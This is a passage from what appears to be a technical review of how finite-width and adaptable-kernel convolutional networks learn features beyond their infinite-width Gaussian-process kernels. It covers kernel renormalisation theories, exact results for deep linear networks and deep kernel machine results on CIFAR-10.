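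Aitchison also suggests a possible reason why trained convolutional networks did better than locally connected ones with the same kernel. With finitely many channels, the kernel varies from one random network to the next, which makes it possible to learn a better kernel from the data. Sharing filters increases this variation when different parts of the image are alike.

Naveh and Ringel worked out what this means for learning in a network with $n$ channels and no nonlinearity:

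$$f(x)=\sum_{a=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_{j,a}\;w_j\cdot x_{[a]} .$$

The image consists of $d$ non-overlapping patches $x_{[a]}$ of $s$ pixels each. All patches share the filters $w_j$, but each patch has its own readout weights $v_{j,a}$. The infinite-width kernel is proportional to $x\cdot x'$, the same as for a fully connected linear network.

Suppose a one-channel network of the same form generates the labels. Its filter and readout contain $d+s$ numbers, but the kernel has to learn $ds$ independent coefficients. With 30 patches of 30 pixels, that is 60 numbers compared with 900. Naveh and Ringel's theory implies that a network with $n$ channels needs on the order of $\sqrt{n\,ds}$ examples, while the kernel needs on the order of $ds$. The network's advantage therefore shrinks as $n$ grows and disappears when $n$ is about $ds$.

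To derive this, they showed that the average prediction of the finite network is close to Gaussian process regression on altered targets. Let $\varepsilon_\mu$ be the remaining error on training example $\mu$, divided by the noise variance. The target of example $\nu$ shifts by

$$\Delta_\nu=\sum_{r\ge3}\frac{1}{(r-1)!}\sum_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{r-1}}\kappa_{\nu,\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{r-1}}\,\varepsilon_{\mu_1}\cdots\varepsilon_{\mu_{r-1}} .$$

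The cumulants $\kappa$ of the network's prior measure how far it departs from a Gaussian. A cumulant of order $r$ shrinks as $n^{1-r/2}$, but the inner sum has one term for every combination of $r-1$ training examples, so even a small departure can matter when the dataset is large. The errors $\varepsilon$ in turn depend on the shifts, so both must be solved for together.

Naveh and Ringel tested the theory by training networks with small gradient steps, weight decay and added random noise. This procedure samples from the Bayesian posterior if it runs for long enough. The theory's predictions became more accurate as the training set grew from 62 to 650 examples, including at channel numbers where the network did far better than the kernel.

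Averaged over many trained networks, the covariance of the filters has extra variance in the direction of the true filter for any finite number of channels $n$. In a single network, this signal shrinks as $1/n$ while random variation shrinks only as $\sqrt{s/n}$, so with enough channels the two can't be distinguished. In one experiment, the predicted threshold was 473 channels. Below it, one eigenvalue of the filter covariance separated from the rest, and its eigenvector pointed partly along the true filter.

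### How the filters adapt in nonlinear networks

*Separation of scales and a thermodynamic description of feature learning* (Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel, 2023) extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with several layers. It starts from the premise that, with many channels, neighbouring layers affect each other almost entirely through covariances. The values within a layer stay close to Gaussian, but the data change their covariance.

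For the same architecture with an error-function nonlinearity, let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the $s$ weights in a filter. The effective kernel is

$$k_\Sigma(x,x')=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{d}\sum_a G_\Sigma\bigl(x_{[a]},x'_{[a]}\bigr),$$

where $G_\Sigma$ is the expected product of the two activations when the filter weights have covariance $\Sigma$. This is still a flattened kernel, because it compares only patches at the same position. But training can now give more weight to some patterns within a patch than to others. If the initial variance of a filter weight is $\sigma_w^2/s$, the new covariance satisfies

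$$\Sigma^{-1}=\frac{s}{\sigma_w^2}I-\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[\bigl(\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top-(K_\Sigma+\sigma_\epsilon^2I)^{-1}\bigr)\frac{\partial K_\Sigma}{\partial\Sigma}\right].$$

Here $K_\Sigma$ is the kernel matrix of the training set, and $\varepsilon$ is the vector of training errors divided by the noise variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. The term $\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top$ increases the variance of the filters in directions that would help the network correct its remaining errors.

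With weight sharing, the derivative $\partial K_\Sigma/\partial\Sigma$ in this equation is a sum over all $d$ patches, so every patch provides evidence about the same covariance matrix. In a locally connected network, each position would have its own matrix, and only the patches at that position would provide evidence about it.

When the target is linear, with a single true filter, the variance in that filter's direction grows by the factor $1/(1-\chi)$, where

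$$\chi=\frac{\lambda}{n}\left(\frac{m\rho}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}\right)^2 .$$

In this formula, $m$ is the number of training examples, $\lambda$ is the infinite-width kernel's eigenvalue for linear functions, and $\rho$ is the fraction of the target that the network has not yet fitted. Because $\chi$ contains $m^2$, it can be large even when $1/n$ is tiny.

In one experiment, the network had 20 patches of 64 pixels, 1,600 training examples and a noise variance of 0.1. The infinite-width kernel leaves $\rho\approx0.056$ of the target unfitted. Putting that value in the formula gives $\chi=633/n$, so with 640 channels the variance would grow by a factor of 94. This is a large overestimate, because the network fits better as the filters adapt, which reduces $\rho$ and $\chi$. Solving the equations together gives a factor of about 1.5. First-order corrections in $1/n$ omit this feedback, while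 the full equations matched the experiments even where the network's root-mean-square test error was about half that of the kernel.

Seroussi and colleagues also trained a convolutional network with two hidden layers of 100 channels on labels from a one-channel network. The variance of its first-layer filters was 0.254 in the direction of the true filter and 0.039 in random directions. In the second hidden layer, the corresponding variances were 64.4 and 2.3. The values were still almost perfectly Gaussian.

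The paper's most realistic test used a five-layer Myrtle network with pooling, ReLUs and 256 channels, trained on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. Training considerably changed the distributions in the network's hidden layers. Most stayed close to Gaussian, but those for the strongest patterns in the first two layers did not. The test supports the theory's assumptions for this network but does not predict the network's accuracy.

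With the standard scaling of the weights, convolutional networks showed appreciable feature learning with many channels, while fully connected networks showed it only at widths of a few units, which is too narrow for the theory to apply.

### One scale factor or a weight for every pair of patches

*Lecture notes* (2026) distinguishes theories in which the data rescale a kernel from theories in which they change its structure, and credits Seroussi and colleagues with pioneering the second kind. Aiudi and colleagues found that either effect can occur in networks with a single hidden layer, depending on the architecture.

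The analysis uses the proportional limit, in which the number of training examples $m$ and the number of channels $n$ both go to infinity while $m/n$ stays fixed. In the ordinary infinite-width limit, this ratio goes to zero. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 512 channels, the ratio is almost 100, so treating it as zero is questionable.

For Bayesian networks with an odd nonlinearity and squared error, a fully connected network then predicts like a Gaussian process with the kernel

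$$k_{\text{eff}}(x,x')=r\,\sigma_w^2\,E[\phi(u)\phi(v)] ,$$

where $r$ is a single number that depends on the training data. A convolutional network with a flattened output has the effective kernel

$$k_{\text{eff}}(x,x')=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{d}\sum_{a,a'}R_{a,a'}\;Q^1_{a,a'}(x,x') ,$$

where $R$ is a $d\times d$ matrix that also depends on the data. The array $Q^1$ is the same as in the infinite-width recursion, but its entries for different positions now affect the output. Aiudi and colleagues call the first change global kernel renormalisation and the second local.

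With infinitely many channels, $R$ is the identity matrix and the formula gives the flattened kernel. If every entry of $R$ were $1/d$, it would give the pooled kernel. A flattened network with finitely many channels can therefore learn to compare patterns at different positions, if this helps predict the labels.

Aiudi and colleagues determine $R$ from a pair of matrix equations. Eliminating one of the two unknown matrices shows that $R$ minimises

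$$n\,\bigl(\mathrm{tr}\,R-\log\det R\bigr)+y^\top(K_R+\sigma_\epsilon^2I)^{-1}y+\log\det(K_R+\sigma_\epsilon^2I) ,$$

where $y$ contains the labels and $K_R$ is the effective kernel on the training set. The first part is smallest when $R$ is the identity, and its weight grows with the number of channels. The rest favours kernels that make the observed labels probable.

Close to the infinite-width limit, the solution has a simple form. Let $K^{a,a'}$ be the matrix of values $\frac{\sigma_w^2}{d}Q^1_{a,a'}$ for all pairs of training images, $K$ the flattened kernel matrix, and $u=K^{-1}y$. Without noise,

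$$R_{a,a'}\approx\delta_{a,a'}+\frac1n\left[u^\top K^{a,a'}u-\mathrm{tr}\bigl(K^{a,a'}K^{-1}\bigr)\right],$$

where $\delta_{a,a'}$ is 1 if the positions are equal and 0 otherwise. To this order, $R_{a,a'}$ is also the posterior average of the product of two readout weights in the same channel, divided by their prior variance. Training in effect chooses the weight correlations that Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk specified in advance.

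The four-pixel strips show the effect in a linear network with filters of size three, circular padding, no biases and $\sigma_w^2=1$. The training set contains $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$, both labelled 1. The flattened kernel gives these inputs a covariance of zero and a variance of $\tfrac14$ each. The formula gives $R_{1,2}=R_{2,3}=R_{4,1}=\tfrac{4}{3n}$, because these are the pairs of positions where the two feature maps match.

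A new input, $(0,0,1,0)$, is the next shift in the sequence. Its covariance with $(0,1,0,0)$ rises from zero to $\tfrac{2}{9n}$, so the network has learned from one shifted pair that shifts tend to preserve the label. With 10 channels, the new covariance is about 9 percent of the original variance. If the two training labels had opposite signs, the new covariance would be negative.

The table compares the three architectures. In it, $k_{a,a'}$ stands for $\frac{\sigma_w^2}{d}Q^1_{a,a'}(x,x')$ and $k$ for the fully connected kernel. The last column gives the learned covariance between $(0,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,0)$.

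| Network | Infinite width | Proportional limit | Learned covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | $k$ | $r\,k$ | 0 |
| Locally connected | $\sum_a k_{a,a}$ | $\sum_a r_a k_{a,a}$ | 0 |
| Convolutional, flattened | $\sum_a k_{a,a}$ | $\sum_{a,a'}R_{a,a'}k_{a,a'}$ | $2/(9n)$ |

The locally connected network can weight some positions more than others, but it cannot relate a pattern at one position to the same pattern at another. The fully connected network can only rescale its kernel. Changing the prior variance of the output weights has the same effect, so a finite fully connected network cannot outperform an infinitely wide one with the best variance. Without noise, the scale factor $r$ cancels from the mean prediction.

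### Experiments with one hidden layer

Aiudi and colleagues measured how training changes the similarities between hidden representations. They used random inputs labelled by a linear rule, and increased the number of examples and the width together. The change shrank in proportion to one over the width in fully connected networks, but did not disappear in convolutional ones. They trained these networks with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, so the theory's prediction held outside its Bayesian setting.

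The similarities are only an indirect test because they are not the effective kernel. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* makes the same distinction for wide networks, in which the average similarities in a layer can stay within order $1/N$ of their infinite-width values while a different, renormalised kernel determines the predictions.

A second experiment measured test loss on 500 greyscale CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes, reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. The filters did not overlap, and a filter the size of the whole image made the network fully connected. The fully connected network's loss fell steadily with width and was lowest at infinite width. Convolutional networks with smaller filters did best with about 50 channels, and their loss rose towards the infinite-width value as width increased further. Aiudi and colleagues describe the agreement with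 their theory as qualitative.

The derivation approximates certain sums as Gaussian, with an informal justification. It also suggests that the image should grow with the training set while the number of patches stays fixed, so the patches must be much larger than ordinary 3 × 3 filters.

Local renormalisation, at least with one hidden layer, also does not explain why trained pooled networks outperform their kernels. With a linear activation, a globally pooled network is a fully connected network applied to the average patch, so the data can only rescale its kernel. The explanation must involve nonlinear features, the layers before the pooling, or the training method.

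### Exact results for deep linear networks

*Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact prior and posterior, without a Gaussian approximation, of a flattened convolutional network with any number of linear layers, provided that each layer has more channels than there are positions.

The prior is a mixture of Gaussian processes. Each has a kernel of the form

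$$k_W(x,x')=c\sum_{a,a'}T_{a,a'}(W_1,\dots,W_L)\;x_a\cdot x'_{a'} ,$$

where $x_a$ contains the colour values at position $a$ and $c$ is a constant. There is one random $d\times d$ matrix $W_\ell$ for each of the $L$ hidden layers. It is the average of $n$ terms $gg^\top$, where $g$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussians. A recursion combines these matrices into $T$, averaging over the places in the filter at each layer. For one hidden layer, Bassetti and colleagues confirm that this has the same structure as local renormalisation.

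Conditioning on the labels gives more weight to the kernels in the mixture that explain the labels well. For a fixed dataset, this effect shrinks as $n$ grows, because the probability of matrices $W_\ell$ far from the identity falls exponentially in $n$ while the evidence from the labels stays the same size. In the limit, every $W_\ell$ is the identity and the kernel is fixed.

A different scaling prevents this. If the outputs are divided by $\sqrt n$ and the noise variance by $n$, the evidence from the labels also grows in proportion to $n$. The posterior then concentrates on the matrices that minimise

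$$\frac12\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bigl(\mathrm{tr}\,W_\ell-\log\det W_\ell\bigr)+\frac12\,y^\top(K_W+\sigma_\epsilon^2I)^{-1}y ,$$

where $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the noise variance before rescaling. (The printed version subtracts the second term, which appears to be a sign error.) The kernel now depends on the labels even with infinitely many channels. Infinite width alone therefore does not prevent feature learning. The fixed kernel also depends on how the outputs and the noise scale with the width.

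*Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* (Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli, 2026) proves for a broad class of convolutional networks that the probability of an atypical covariance falls exponentially with the number of channels, both under the prior and under the posterior after finitely many observations. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) treats feature learning in wide Bayesian networks as an effect of such rare events, and reports that the corresponding rates accurately predict the behaviour of finite networks. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* gives an approximate theory of the proportional limit for deep nonlinear networks that are fully connected rather than convolutional.

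### Infinite width with an adaptable kernel

If the kernels underperform because they don't learn features, then an infinitely wide model that can adapt its kernel should be more accurate. Milsom and colleagues tested this with convolutional deep kernel machines, which are infinitely wide deep Gaussian processes. Each layer is a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the layer below. As in the rescaled linear networks, the labels continue to affect the kernels as the width grows.

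The model has no individual features or filters. Each layer $\ell$ instead has a matrix $G^\ell$ of similarities between positions in the training images. Let $K(G^{\ell-1})$ be the matrix that the usual convolutional recursion would compute from the layer below. Training chooses the matrices to maximise

$$\log P(Y\mid G^L)-\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\nu_\ell\,D\bigl(G^\ell\,\|\,K(G^{\ell-1})\bigr) ,$$

where $P(Y\mid G^L)$ is the probability of the labels $Y$ given the last layer and

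$$D(G\,\|\,K)=\frac12\bigl[\mathrm{tr}(K^{-1}G)-\log\det(K^{-1}G)-p\bigr]$$

for matrices of size $p\times p$. The penalty $D$ is zero if $G=K$, so very large values of $\nu_\ell$ give back the fixed NNGP kernel. Smaller values let the labels change the similarities at every layer. The trace and log-determinant also appear in the linear theory, where they measure the cost of moving away from the infinite-width kernel.

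The full matrices would be impossible to store because the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images contain 51.2 million positions. Milsom and colleagues therefore learned similarities only for a much smaller set of artificial points that summarise the training data. The computation then grows linearly with the number of images instead of with its cube, and their largest model trained in about 77 GPU hours.

The convolutional deep kernel machine of Milsom and colleagues reached 92.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 72 percent on CIFAR-100. The best fixed kernel reached 91.2 percent on CIFAR-10. This improvement is modest, and adaptation may not account for all of it, because the two methods also differ in architecture, normalisation and their use of the training data. Milsom and colleagues conclude that the model reduces the gap to real networks but does not close it.

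A later deep kernel machine closed the gap with a trained network in one comparison. *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (2024) reports 94.52 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a deep kernel machine based on a residual network and 94.55 percent for a neural network with the same architecture trained with Adam, a difference that is not statistically significant. This is the strongest evidence that an infinitely wide convolutional model can match a trained network once its kernel can adapt, but it does not show that the model would match networks trained in other ways.
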